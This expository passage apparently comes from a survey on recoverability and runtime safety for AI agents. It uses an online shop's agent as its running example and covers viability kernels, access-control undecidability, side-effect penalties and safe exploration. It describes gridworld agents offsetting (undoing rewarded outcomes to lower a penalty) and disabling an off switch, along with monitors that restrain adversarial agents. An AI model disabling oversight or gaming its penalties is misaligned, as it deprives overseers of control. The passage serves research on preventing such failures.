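Some of the shop's failures, such as an overdrawn account or customer data on a public page, are easy to define, but others are not. Zheng and colleagues observe that a goal such as "do not harm humans" is often too ambiguous to formalise, while pixels and raw sensor signals are precise but have no meaning that a safety rule could use.

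Ramnauth and colleagues try a middle route with scores. One of their rules requires a reply to show enough empathy when a user is frustrated. If the required score is 0.50, a reply that scores 0.47 passes with a tolerance of 0.05 but fails with a tolerance of 0.01. Both tolerances are defensible, so two careful designers could define different failure sets for the same conversation.

An incomplete list of failures makes the recoverable set too large. Let F be the true failure set and F′ a list that leaves some failures out. Any course of action that avoids everything in F also avoids everything in F′, so

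Viab(F) ⊆ Viab(F′)

An engineer who works from F′ gets an outer approximation of the recoverable set, which is dangerous because it can include states that are not recoverable. Wang and colleagues warn that a planner cannot protect against a hazard that its cost function omits. Listing too many failures shrinks the set instead, and conflicting rules can leave it empty.

The shop has no target set, because its task is never finished and it has no equivalent of a car standing still. An engineer can still define a viability kernel, but she needs a substitute for the target before she can say that the shop has recovered.

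### A question about ordinary computers that no algorithm can answer

If someone did supply all the ingredients, computing the set exactly might still be impossible. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that this can happen even for a simple part of an ordinary computer system.

They modeled the rules that determine who may use which file as a table with a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. The cells hold rights, such as "own" or "read". Users change the table through commands. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then carries out a fixed list of simple operations that add or delete a right or create or destroy a subject or an object. Commands contain no loops or branches. For example, Sam creates a file called Data and becomes its owner, which lets him give Joe the right to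 read it.

Harrison and colleagues asked whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given table, can put a given right into a cell that did not already hold it. If none can, the table is safe for that right. This is a reachability question in which the failure set contains the tables where the right has leaked, and the users' commands are the disturbance. The safe tables form the recoverable region of a fallback that does nothing. The answer is useful only if trusted users are first removed from the table. Otherwise every table would count as unsafe, because an owner can always give away access to his own file. An engineer makes the same kind of choice when she decides which human responses belong in Ξ.

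The proof turns the table into a Turing machine, an abstract computer that moves along an endless tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a finite list of rules. No algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever enter its final internal state. The construction has four parts:

1. Each tape cell that the machine has visited becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
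2. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that its subject holds over itself.
3. The machine's internal state also becomes a right, held by the subject whose cell the machine is reading.
4. Each rule of the machine becomes a command.

Take the rule "in state q, on reading b, write x, move left and go to state p". The matching command checks for q and b, deletes them, and enters x in the same place and p one subject to the left. On a tape that reads a, b, c, d, it has this effect:

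| Subject | Rights over itself before | Rights over itself after |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ | a | a, p |
| s₂ | b, q | x |
| s₃ | c | c |
| s₄ | d, end | d, end |

The right "end" marks the last cell so far. When the machine moves past it, another command creates a new subject. At most one command applies at any moment, so users can only run the machine. The right that stands for the final state appears in the table exactly when the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could decide safety for every table could therefore decide whether an arbitrary Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do.

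For some protection systems, no algorithm can decide safety, even if it is written for that system alone. One example is a system built from a Turing machine that can imitate all others.

Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found that Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's undecidability proof overlooks machines that start in their final state, which a simple check repairs. They also criticised the definition of safety because it counts a leak when a user loses a right and then regains it. They preferred to ask whether a right can appear in a cell that lacked it at the start, and showed that this is undecidable too. Their version is a property of states, like the failure sets used here.

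The shop's agent works among such systems and may be able to change permissions in them. So no single algorithm can compute the exact recoverable set for every environment where someone might place an agent.

### What the theorem leaves possible

The proof needs an unlimited supply of new subjects, and real computers are finite. If what users can create is limited, the question becomes decidable, because the deletion algorithm for viability kernels must stop when the number of states is finite. But Harrison and colleagues showed that even when no command can create anything, the question is among the hardest that can be solved with memory polynomial in the size of the problem, and known methods can take exponential time. Ten programs, ten files and three rights give 300 yes-or-no entries for access to the files, so there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible tables.

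Restricting the commands can make the question much easier. Harrison and colleagues found an algorithm for systems in which each command performs only one operation. A command can check that a right is present but never that one is absent, so deleting things does not help anyone to bring about a leak. A newly created subject has no rights, and no single command can both create it and mark it, so one new subject can stand in for all the others. As a result, the shortest route to a leak has a maximum length of

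g(|S| + 1)(|O| + 1) + 1

where g is the number of rights, |S| the number of subjects and |O| the number of objects, which include the subjects. For ten programs, ten files and three rights this is 694 commands, and an algorithm only has to look that far. Tripunitara and Li found that the argument fails for the original definition, under which deletions can matter, and holds for theirs. (They also repaired it for the original definition, with slightly longer limits.) The restriction is severe, though. Such a system cannot create a file and record its owner in one command, and Harrison and colleagues themselves called this class not terribly realistic.

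O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, describes a system that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented in the same year, whose security is decidable in time proportional to its size. Their take-grant model lets users create new objects, so growth alone does not make the question undecidable. Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, a set of lecture notes, lists safety as undecidable even in the monotonic case, where users can never delete a right or destroy anything.

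An engineer can also use a test that sometimes gives no answer. Harrison and colleagues compare the problem with ambiguity in the grammars of programming languages, which is undecidable in general. Language designers use a test that proves many grammars unambiguous, including those of most programming languages, and gives no answer for the rest. A similar test for world states would give an inner approximation of the recoverable set. Harrison and colleagues knew of no test for protection systems that covered as many useful cases, and they expected one to be very difficult to find.

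### Obstacles of principle, cost and specification

Undecidability in principle rules out only an exact method that works in every case. Hidden state is also an obstacle in principle, because if nothing records whether the customer has read the email, no amount of computing will reveal it. A monitor can stay cautious by refusing any action that would be unrecoverable in at least one of the worlds that fit its records, but then the shop's agent could hardly ever send an email.

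Having many state variables makes the recoverable set slow to compute. Faster computers, better algorithms or a helpful structure in the system can shorten the computation, as they did for the swarm of drones with 72 variables. The open world has far more variables, but if size were the only problem, similar progress would still be possible.

The failure set is hard to specify. Computation can't settle whether a blunt reply to an upset customer counts as harm. The shop's owner has to decide, within whatever limits the law sets, and other people may disagree with her. Once she has decided, the only remaining problem may be the amount of computation. But even a neural network that handles 80 dimensions needs someone to specify which states are failures.

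### The argument over transfer in 2026

Ramnauth and colleagues argue that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current agents, need certified operating regions, verified fallbacks and formal conditions for switching between the two, as robots already have. They built a system in which a second model, the observer, checks each proposed reply against a set of rules and the conversation history. In a comparison on small talk, a model with carefully written instructions drifted back towards giving information and advice, while the observer kept the conversation to small talk. This is evidence that a monitor can hold a behaviour steady over many turns, but not evidence of a certified region, because the observer estimates safety from scores and nobody has proved a bound on its errors.

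Their autism-therapy robot comes closer. It works in people's homes, and separate classifiers, including one that detects whether a person is present, determine when it may start a conversation. This gives it an operating region whose condition software can check, but the region covers only one activity and does not address recovery after a conversation goes wrong.

Bensalem and colleagues go further, though only in a proposed design. Their architecture checks a plan against the user's intent and the rules, then against the current state of the world, and then during execution. Each check has a contract that holds with some probability. If each held with a probability of 0.99, given that the earlier ones had held, a plan would pass safely through all three with a probability of about 0.97. If failures were also independent across plans, the chance of completing 100 plans without a failure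 would be only about 5%. This does not count against the design, but the individual probabilities would have to be very high for an agent that works all day. Estimating them is one of the problems that Bensalem and colleagues leave open, because the steps of an agent's run are not independent samples. They cite benchmark results in which none of 16 agents scored above 60% for safety, which supports the need for such a system but does not show that it is feasible.

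Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, hold that complete verification of AI systems that act physically in an open world remains infeasible. They give reasons, such as imperfect perception and unpredictable people, but no proof, and their article grew out of discussions at a research meeting. Harrison and colleagues have a proof, but it addresses a narrower question. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, which has the same first author as Zheng and colleagues' article, adds that the link between physical observations and symbolic concepts is often incomplete in open-world environments, and that perception alone cannot remove this uncertainty.

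The two sides disagree less than their claims suggest. Zheng and colleagues recommend restricted regions and safe fallbacks because they consider complete verification out of reach, and Ramnauth and colleagues claim no absolute guarantee. They still disagree about whether a region small enough to certify would be large enough for useful work, and whether a monitor could reliably tell when the agent is about to leave it. None of these papers tests either point on a general-purpose agent. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* avoids much of the difficulty by using foundation models as assistants that do not control the machine directly. The shop owner could not adopt that restriction without giving up most of what she wants the agent to do.

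Two narrower systems show what carries over to software. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) places a gate in front of changes that agents propose to cloud infrastructure. The gate can enforce the approval procedure strictly, but its judgement of whether a change is semantically correct is probabilistic and depends on calibration. *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for advice that language models give to industrial plants, has an independent evaluator decide whether each proposed action is eligible. It borrows the separation between an untrusted component and a trusted check from Simplex, but does not claim its formal guarantees.

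Even that separation may be weaker than it looks. According to the draft paper *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), nobody had precisely stated the conditions under which engineers can replace the untrusted model without repeating the safety argument, and a widely used certification method violates those conditions. If that is right, a team that upgrades its agent's model may have to certify the whole system again.

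## What counts as recovery when the task has no fixed goal region?

Without a target set, the owner of the online shop needs another way to tell whether the shop has recovered from a mistake. Sustainability scientists, ecologists and reinforcement learning researchers (who train agents by reward) have faced versions of this problem and offer five answers between them. These are easiest to compare on a single case.

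Suppose the shop's agent spends a night moving 10,000 customer accounts from an old database to a new one. It corrupts 200 rows, which now hold wrong addresses and garbled order histories. It also mistakenly emails 50 customers that their accounts are closed. That night, 30 other customers change their addresses on the website, which saves the changes in the new database. In the morning the owner notices the errors and halts the agent. The old database still exists.

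### Staying within limits

The viability kernel is defined by limits and doesn't need a target. The shop's owner might require that every parcel goes to the right address, the bank account stays in credit, and customer data stay private. By this standard, the shop is in good order if some course of action can keep it within all three limits forever, whatever else has changed.

Some sustainability scientists treat the whole planet this way, because humanity has limits to respect but no final state to reach. Jobst Heitzig and colleagues published a framework for this in 2016 and worked through models with two variables by hand. Kittel, Koch and colleagues (2017), in *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions*, automated the analysis and applied it to a model with three. A is the carbon in the atmosphere above the pre-industrial level,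 in billions of tonnes. Y is the world's yearly economic output. S is knowledge of renewable energy, measured by how much of that energy people have produced so far. With time in years, the variables change as follows:

dA/dt = E − A/50

dY/dt = (0.03 − θA)·Y

dS/dt = R − S/50

E stands for emissions from fossil fuels and R for the production of renewable energy. Both depend on Y and S, because a bigger economy uses more energy, and greater knowledge makes renewables cheaper. The constant θ measures climate damage. Output grows by 3% a year when A is zero and stops growing when A reaches 350.

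Kittel and colleagues require A to stay below 345, which corresponds to 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and Y to stay above 40 trillion dollars, roughly the world's output in 2000. Policymakers can halve the basic growth rate or halve the cost of renewable energy relative to fossil fuels.

The kernel of this model has several parts. In the "shelter", renewables are already so cheap that the world stays within both limits without any policy. In the "backwater", the economy still runs on fossil fuels, and climate damage cancels out its growth. The world can stay within both limits there only if the slow-growth policy continues forever, and it can never reach the shelter. The estimated present state of the world lies between the two, in a "time-limited lake". From there, slow growth can keep the world within both limits forever, while cheaper renewables lead to the shelter, but only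 after a period over the carbon limit. The world cannot stay in the lake, so the choice has a deadline.

Reducing the Earth to three variables makes the model less realistic. It replaces the carbon cycle with a single decay rate and assumes that emissions cause warming immediately. Kittel and colleagues call their estimate of how fast knowledge of renewables fades "a very coarse guess". They add that a limit on total output ignores how people share it.

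The result also depends on the limits and controls chosen. The published boundary for carbon dioxide is 350 parts per million, with a zone of uncertainty up to 450, and Kittel and colleagues used 450. The atmosphere was at about 400, so under a limit of 350 the present state would be outside the kernel. The backwater also disappears if policy cannot bring basic growth below about 2.95% a year, only slightly less than the default of 3%.

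The shop could also stay within its limits without repairing the damage. A clerk could phone the 200 customers before every dispatch indefinitely, and no parcel would go astray, but the order histories would stay garbled because none of the limits covers them. The main objection to defining recovery by limits alone is that a system can lose anything nobody thought to protect and still count as recovered.

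### Returning to a baseline

When a task has no fixed goal, an engineer can use a baseline as the target set. A baseline is the state or course of events with which the agent's effects are compared. A state is recoverable if some sequence of actions leads from it back to the baseline.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied baselines as a way to stop agents from causing damage that their instructions never mentioned. At each step the agent earns its task reward minus a penalty, β·d(x; x′), where x is the current state, x′ is the baseline and β sets the weight of the penalty. The simplest penalty measures how hard it is to get back:

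d(x; x′) = 1 − R(x; x′), where R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᴺ]

Here N is the number of steps needed to reach state y from state x, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. R is close to 1 if y is a few steps away and 0 if the agent can never reach it.

The obvious baseline is the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a gridworld, a small simulated world of squares, representing a sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish to a customer, who eats it, and the agent only has to walk to a goal square. With this baseline, two of the three penalties they tested led the agent to take the dish off the belt, because an eaten meal can never return to its starting state. The third, a penalty for being unable to return to the starting state, did not have this effect, but only because that state was out of reach whatever the agent did, so the penalty never changed.

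A shop agent that uses last night's database as its baseline would restore the old copy and erase the 30 address changes customers have made since then. It would also have a reason to stop customers from making more.

The second baseline is inaction, the world as it would have been if the agent had done nothing. The 30 customers would have changed their addresses anyway, so the agent gains nothing by undoing their changes. But this baseline has another fault, called offsetting. In a second gridworld, a vase on a belt will break at the end unless the agent lifts it off, which earns a reward. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. Under many of the penalties, the agent lifted the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt.

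In the shop, the migration itself is a deviation, because without the agent the accounts would still be in the old database. An agent rewarded for moving them could then lower its penalty by moving them back.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed a third baseline, stepwise inaction, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. The agent is therefore penalized only once for an effect and gains nothing by reversing it later. Every penalty Krakovna and colleagues tried with this baseline passed both the sushi and vase tests. To catch delayed effects, the method simulates what would happen if the agent took the action and then did nothing, and compares this with what would happen if it did nothing from that step on.

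The simulation can still miss something. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give the example of an agent that has to go to the store:

1. The agent opens the front door. If it does nothing more, the wind will blow in and break a vase, so it pays a penalty for the vase now.
2. It steps outside. The door is open, so a broken vase is now what happens by default.
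3. Closing the door would save the vase, but leaving it open costs nothing more, so the agent walks on.

The 50 emails raise the same problem. Once the agent has sent them, the baseline includes customers who believe their accounts are closed, so the agent has no reason to send a correction.

For this reason, Krakovna and colleagues recommended in 2020 that the comparison start from the beginning of the task. That baseline had produced offsetting in 2018, and the 2020 experiments did not include the vase on the belt.

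All versions of the inaction baseline also assume that doing nothing is harmless. In an example from the 2018 paper, an agent drives along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car does not count as harm. Doing nothing halfway through a migration is similarly bad.

An exact return to a baseline may also be impossible, and then further changes don't raise the penalty. For example, nobody can make the 50 customers forget the email. Once one customer has read it, R is 0 and the penalty is at its maximum, so sending the other 49 emails doesn't increase it.

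### Keeping other tasks possible

Krakovna and colleagues tested this weakness with a box that blocks the agent's way to a goal. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it is stuck for good, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the right. Neither push allows an exact return to the start, since the agent ends up on the other side of the box. The penalty based on returning to the start was therefore the same for both, so the agent took the shorter route and pushed the box into the corner.

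Their replacement, relative reachability, counts every state that the agent can no longer reach as easily as it could have from the baseline:

d(x; x′) = (1/|X|) · Σ over all states y of max(R(x′; y) − R(x; y), 0)

Pushing a box into a corner makes many more states unreachable than moving it to the right. With this penalty, the agent took the longer route under all three baselines.

In the shop, suppose that γ is 0.9 and that settling a warranty claim from a customer's order history normally takes one step, so the reachability of a settled claim is 0.9. If the history is garbled but the old database survives, the agent must first spend three steps on repair. Reachability falls to 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and the loss is 0.24. If the agent has also deleted the old database, reachability is 0 and the loss is the full 0.9. Unlike a test for exact return, the measure distinguishes the repairable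 mistake from the permanent one.

Attainable utility preservation, from Turner and colleagues, uses goals instead of states. The designer supplies a set of extra reward functions, which need not have anything to do with the task. For each one, Qᵢ(x, a) is the most reward the agent could collect in the long run if it took action a now. The penalty adds up how much the action changes these amounts:

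Penalty(x, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(x, a) − Qᵢ(x, nothing)|

The agent then maximises r(x, a) − λ·Penalty(x, a)/Scale(x), where r is the task reward, λ sets how cautious the agent is, and Scale(x) is the sum of the Qᵢ for doing nothing.

Turner and colleagues generated the extra reward functions at random, and in one set of tests only five were enough to prevent side effects. They take this as evidence that an agent able to achieve one goal tends to be able to achieve others. If so, an agent can preserve its ability to achieve the owner's real goal without knowing what that goal is.

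They tested attainable utility preservation in five gridworlds. With a perfect model of its surroundings, their agent behaved well in all five, while relative reachability with an inaction baseline failed two. One was a version of the vase on the belt. In the other, an off switch would end the run unless the agent disabled it. Relative reachability did not penalize disabling the switch, because it penalizes only losses and an agent that stays on can reach more states than one that has been switched off. Attainable utility preservation also penalizes gains, so by the same reasoning it would discourage the shop's agent from giving itself the owner's administrator rights.

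The 2020 paper derives a similar rule from a simpler idea, which is that side effects matter because someone may want a different task done in the same place afterwards. The agent earns an extra reward for how quickly it could complete a randomly chosen future task i from its present state. If Nᵢ(x) is the number of steps the task would take, the reward is the average of

γ^max(Nᵢ(x), Nᵢ(x′))

over all the tasks. Because of the maximum, the agent gains nothing by making a task easier than it would have been by default. The agent has no reason to rescue the sushi, since no future task that needs the sushi would have been possible anyway. Krakovna and colleagues proved that this removes the incentive to interfere in worlds without chance events. In such worlds it also creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

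The table gives the average number of unwanted acts per run for several extra rewards, calculated exactly, in small gridworlds. In the last column, the agent collects coins and can reach them faster by wedging two boxes against walls.

| Extra reward | Takes the sushi | Breaks a vase | Wedges the box | Wedges boxes while collecting coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
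| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, inaction baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even in these worlds, the exact calculation ran out of memory with three boxes, so a neural network replaced it. The agent using the network wedged about one box per run, compared with three for an agent with no extra reward.

Sending emails creates a further difficulty. Suppose that each customer either has or has not received a certain message. Once the agent emails one customer, it can never again reach the half of all states in which that customer has not received the message. Relative reachability with equal weights therefore gives the first email a penalty of 0.5, even if the owner asked for it. Ten emails raise the penalty to 0.999, so the next 40 add almost nothing. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people care about, perhaps by learning the weights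 from human feedback. That would help, but someone would then have to judge which states matter, and the method was supposed to avoid that work.

The measures also describe what the agent could still do, but the shop's owner needs to know what the owner could still do. An agent that encrypted the customer database and kept the key would lose almost nothing under these measures.

*Anticipatory Planning* (2023) applies the idea of future tasks to a robot that tidies blocks, and measures the expected cost of those tasks instead of whether they are possible. In one example, the robot must first move a block to the red region. A short-sighted planner clears the way by putting another block in the blue region, where it obstructs the next task. The anticipatory planner accepts a slightly higher cost on the first task to put that block out of the way.

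*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to language-model agents by replacing the Q-values with scores from several overseers, such as smaller models. The penalty is how far these scores differ between an action and a cautious default, such as doing nothing. The system becomes more cautious after each harmful outcome and less cautious after each harmless one, which keeps the long-run rate of harm near a chosen target. In tests on software repair, weaker overseers held back a stronger agent with adversarial aims. But the scores no longer have to measure which tasks remain possible, and the long-run rate gives no special weight to permanent harm, so deleting the old database counts the same as misspelling a name if each is recorded as one violation.

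### Regaining value

Another approach leaves particular states and tasks aside and considers total reward. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, needed a condition under which an agent that learns by trial and error can make up for its early mistakes. Let hₜ be everything that has happened up to step t. V*(hₜ) is the value, on a scale from 0 to 1, of acting as well as possible from then on. An environment is recoverable if

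max over π of | E[V*(hₜ) after following π*] − E[V*(hₜ) after following π] | → 0 as t → ∞

The first term describes an agent that has followed the best policy π* all along. The second describes one that has followed some other policy π, however bad, and only now switches to the best one. If the environment is recoverable, the gap between them shrinks to nothing as time goes on. (Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, the smallest number that no policy exceeds.)

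Whether an agent can recover affects its regret, the reward it misses by not having followed the best policy from the beginning. A trap is a state, or a group of states, from which the agent can no longer regain most future value. If an early mistake leads into a trap that reduces reward by 0.1 per step, regret is 100 after a thousand steps and 100,000 after a million. Regret grows linearly, so the average loss per step never falls.

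Leike and colleagues proved that regret grows more slowly than time if three conditions hold. The environment must be recoverable, the discounting of future rewards must be well behaved, and the agent must come to act as well as possible from wherever it is. The last condition is not enough by itself, because all actions in a trap may be equally bad, so an agent stuck there is already doing as well as it can. (How an agent could learn this well without falling into a trap is a separate question.)

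Whether an environment meets the condition depends heavily on how the agent discounts the future. Under geometric discounting, a reward t steps away counts γᵗ as much as one now. With γ = 0.99, about 99% of the total weight falls on the next 459 steps, however long the agent has been running. Suppose a mistake takes 20 steps to repair, and the agent earns nothing during the repair and the maximum reward forever after. The agent then loses 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%, of the value, whether the mistake happens at step 100 or step one million. Because this loss does not shrink over time, the environment is not recoverable, even though every mistake takes only 20 steps to repair. To meet the condition, repairs would have to get faster as time went on.

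Leike and colleagues also give a discount function, e^(−√t)/√t, under which the agent looks further ahead over time. The same repair then reduces value by 9.5% at step 10,000 and by 1% at step one million. When the horizon grows this way, any environment with finitely many states is recoverable if the agent can get back to all the states that matter in the long run. So changing only the agent's horizon can change whether an environment counts as recoverable.

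The formula describes whole environments, but an engineer could adapt it to single states by asking whether the best policy from a given state would regain almost all the value that good conduct throughout would have produced. The shop could recover without returning to its starting state, for example if all 50 customers closed their accounts and 50 new ones spent as much.

That result is also the main objection to the definition, because the total hides the old customers' losses. It also assumes that recovery follows the best possible policy, which the owner and her clerk may not be able to carry out.

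### Recovering within a budget

A state outside the limits is also outside the viability kernel, however quickly the system could return. If one parcel has gone to a wrong address, the shop is outside the kernel, even though a phone call could fix the mistake.

Luc Doyen and Patrick Saint-Pierre dealt with this by measuring the minimal time of crisis. This is the shortest total time that a system must spend outside its limits. *A Mathematical Framework for Resilience* (2018) contrasts it with the recovery time τ, the first moment after which both the state and the controls stay acceptable for good:

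τ = the earliest r such that x(s) and u(s) are acceptable for all s ≥ r

Suppose the shop's website goes down on Monday morning, comes back on Tuesday morning, goes down again on Thursday morning, and works from Friday morning onwards. It spends two days in crisis, which reflects how much customers were affected. Its recovery time τ is four days, because the outages aren't over for good until Friday.

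With a time limit T, the recoverable set contains the states from which some course of action brings τ down to T or less. If T is zero, this set is the viability kernel. As T grows, the set expands until it includes every state from which the system can ever return to the kernel. An engineer can therefore make the definition more or less strict by choosing T.

Some lakes have two stable conditions, clear and murky, and phosphorus from farms and sewage can tip them from one to the other. *The Cost of Restoration as a Way of Defining Resilience* (Martin, 2004) defines a lake's resilience by the cost of restoring it. A later study, *Lake eutrophication*, models the phosphorus in the water, the yearly input from human activity and the phosphorus stored in the sediment. For each state, it computes the cost of restoring the wanted condition and the lake's resilience to outside disturbances.

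The cost can also take account of how bad things are in the meantime. *Resilience basins of complex systems* (2021), which applies its method to power grids, adds up the system's shortfall over time and sets a maximum:

cost = ∫ W(shortfall at time t) dt ≤ L

The function W converts a shortfall into a penalty per unit of time, and L is the limit on the total penalty. In the shop, let the shortfall be the number of corrupt rows. If one clerk repairs 20 rows an hour, the 200 rows take ten hours, and the total penalty is 1,000 row-hours (half of 200 × 10). Two clerks finish in five hours, with a total penalty of 500. If the limit is 600, the shop can recover with two clerks but not with one.

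Time limits matter because another disturbance may come before the repair is finished. *Resilience* (2026) makes this point about ecological systems, where slow recovery can be a warning sign. Slowing the breakdown also helps, and the paper describes central banks as in effect buying time during the 2008 financial crisis. The shop's owner could also buy time by holding back parcels until the clerk has finished.

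When disturbances are random, an engineer can ask for a probability of recovery instead of a guarantee. *Extending the viability theory framework of resilience to uncertain dynamics* defines the probability of resilience as the highest achievable probability that the system reaches a robust state within a set time. A robust state is one from which the system is very likely to stay within its limits for a long time. Someone has to choose the time limit and the probability that counts as "very likely".

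A budget is difficult to use because it needs a common unit. Row-hours are easy to count, but the owner also has to put a figure on the distress of 50 customers who think the shop has thrown them out. She may count only the clerk's wages, because she pays those herself. A state can then count as easy to recover from because most of the burden falls on someone else.

### Five states of the shop

To apply the five answers to the shop, the owner has to make some choices. Suppose she keeps her three limits and uses as her baseline the world as it would have been had the agent done nothing. The other tasks she wants to keep possible are shipping, billing, answering customers and settling warranty claims. She measures value by long-run profit and allows two days to get back within the limits for good. The table shows whether the shop can still recover from each state under each answer.

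| State | Limits | Baseline | Other tasks | Value | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 rows are corrupt, the old database survives, and no emails have gone out | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, but 50 customers have read the wrong email | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The old database is gone, and with it 200 order histories | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Angry customers have left, the bank account is overdrawn, and it will take six months to win back the lost trade | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
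| The agent has done no damage, but the shop's only supplier will close next year and the shop will fail | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The five answers agree only when all the damage is to data that the shop can restore. The supplier's failure divides them differently than the agent's mistakes do. Limits and budgets describe the shop's condition regardless of who caused it, so they count the supplier's closure against the present state. The other three compare the shop with how it would be if the agent had acted differently. They don't count the closure, because the supplier would have closed anyway.

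The answer chosen would also change what a monitor allowed. A monitor that required an exact return to the baseline would block every email, even those the owner wants, because customers cannot unread a message. A monitor that checked only her three limits would let the agent delete the old database while 200 order histories in the new one were still garbled.

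## What can be guaranteed about a world that is unknown and only partly observed?

The methods for aircraft and race cars start from a model of how the state changes. An agent starting work at an unfamiliar company has no such model and would ordinarily learn what an action does by taking it. That doesn't work for traps, because the agent learns that an action leads into a trap only after it is in one.

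Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate the difficulty with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which an agent chooses between two untried actions. One brings high reward forever and the other brings low reward forever. The agent can observe nothing beforehand that tells them apart, so no learning method can guarantee a good result. Most reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming ergodicity, which means that some policy leads from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, object that most physical systems would break before an agent had explored much of them. One of their examples is a skier who avoids a valley because it has no lift back up.

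### Why an agent that tries everything finds every trap

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved what happens without that assumption. In their setting, an agent picks an action at each step and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The environment can be any whose probabilities a computer could calculate, and it never restarts. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, its expected future reward approaches the best achievable with probability 1:

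V*(hₜ) − V^π(hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞

Both terms start from the agent's present position, so even an agent in a trap can count as optimal. This requirement is much weaker than slow-growing regret, for which Leike and colleagues had to assume a recoverable environment.

Let E be any event, such as "the agent destroys the shop's only copy of its records". The theorem states that, if the environment has no "heaven", then with probability 1 either E happens or E becomes inaccessible to the agent. E is accessible if two things hold:

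- Some recognisable situation keeps recurring forever.
- Some fixed plan, started in that situation, would bring E about with at least a certain probability, which never shrinks towards zero.

If E is the agent's destruction, the agent is either destroyed or permanently loses every opportunity to be destroyed. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent that could no longer come to harm would have lost much of its ability to act.

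The "no heaven" assumption means that no course of action brings near-maximal reward from some point on. The agent may still receive the maximum reward now and then, even infinitely often. The proof uses an imaginary heaven:

1. Suppose that the agent tries some plan in a recurring situation nine times and never again.
2. Imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the tenth try, and then pays the maximum reward forever. A computer could calculate its probabilities, so the agent's guarantee must cover it.
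3. The agent never makes the tenth try, so its experience is the same in both environments. In the second one, it passes up a value of 1 every time the situation recurs, while its own value stays below 1 by a fixed margin.
4. The gap therefore never closes, which contradicts the guarantee. So the agent must try every plan in every recurring situation infinitely often.

If one of those plans has a 1% chance of destroying the records each time the agent tries it, the records have about a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 tries, and that chance approaches zero as the tries continue. Cohen and colleagues also prove a slightly weaker version of this result for agents whose gap closes only on average. The same result holds for three existing agents with guarantees of this kind, even in an environment that does contain a heaven.

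Cohen and colleagues give an example of what they consider a sensible way to fall short of asymptotic optimality. As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, so he could never rule out that he was missing something wonderful.

The theorem shows that a designer cannot demand eventual optimality in an unknown world and also expect the agent to stay out of reachable traps. It does not predict that a shop's agent will wipe the shop's records, because it sets no deadline and concerns an agent that runs forever, while a shop's agent might run for a few years. Today's language-model agents also have no guarantee of optimality in every computable environment.

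The owner can make some failures inaccessible. If she permanently withdraws the agent's permission to delete backups, and it has no other way to destroy them, the theorem holds and the backups survive. But she has to do this separately for every event she fears, before the agent first tries it, and her list of failures is incomplete.

### Agents that escape the theorem

An agent can avoid this fate by giving up the guarantee of asymptotic optimality. AIXI, a theoretical agent that assigns a probability to every computable environment and maximises its expected reward, is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues show how this can happen using a simplified version of AIXI with two actions. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, with a 50% chance that the date never comes. The discount factor is 0.9.

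At the first step, trying the uncertain action once is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent explores. If it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. A further try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent takes 0.5 forever and may miss a large reward. How cautious it is depends on its starting probabilities, and nothing stops it from entering a trap during its early exploration.

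Cohen and colleagues also designed an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own. It hands control to a mentor when it expects to learn a lot by watching, and otherwise takes the action that looks best. They proved that its reward eventually at least matches the mentor's and that it hands over control less and less often. They tested it in a ten-by-ten gridworld where each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap with a permanent penalty. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than its mentor and the three asymptotically optimal agents, and it handed over control on about 7% of steps.

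Mentee's safety guarantee covers only exploration. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee could still generalise badly and destroy itself while doing what it believes is best.

### Growing a set outward from known safe states

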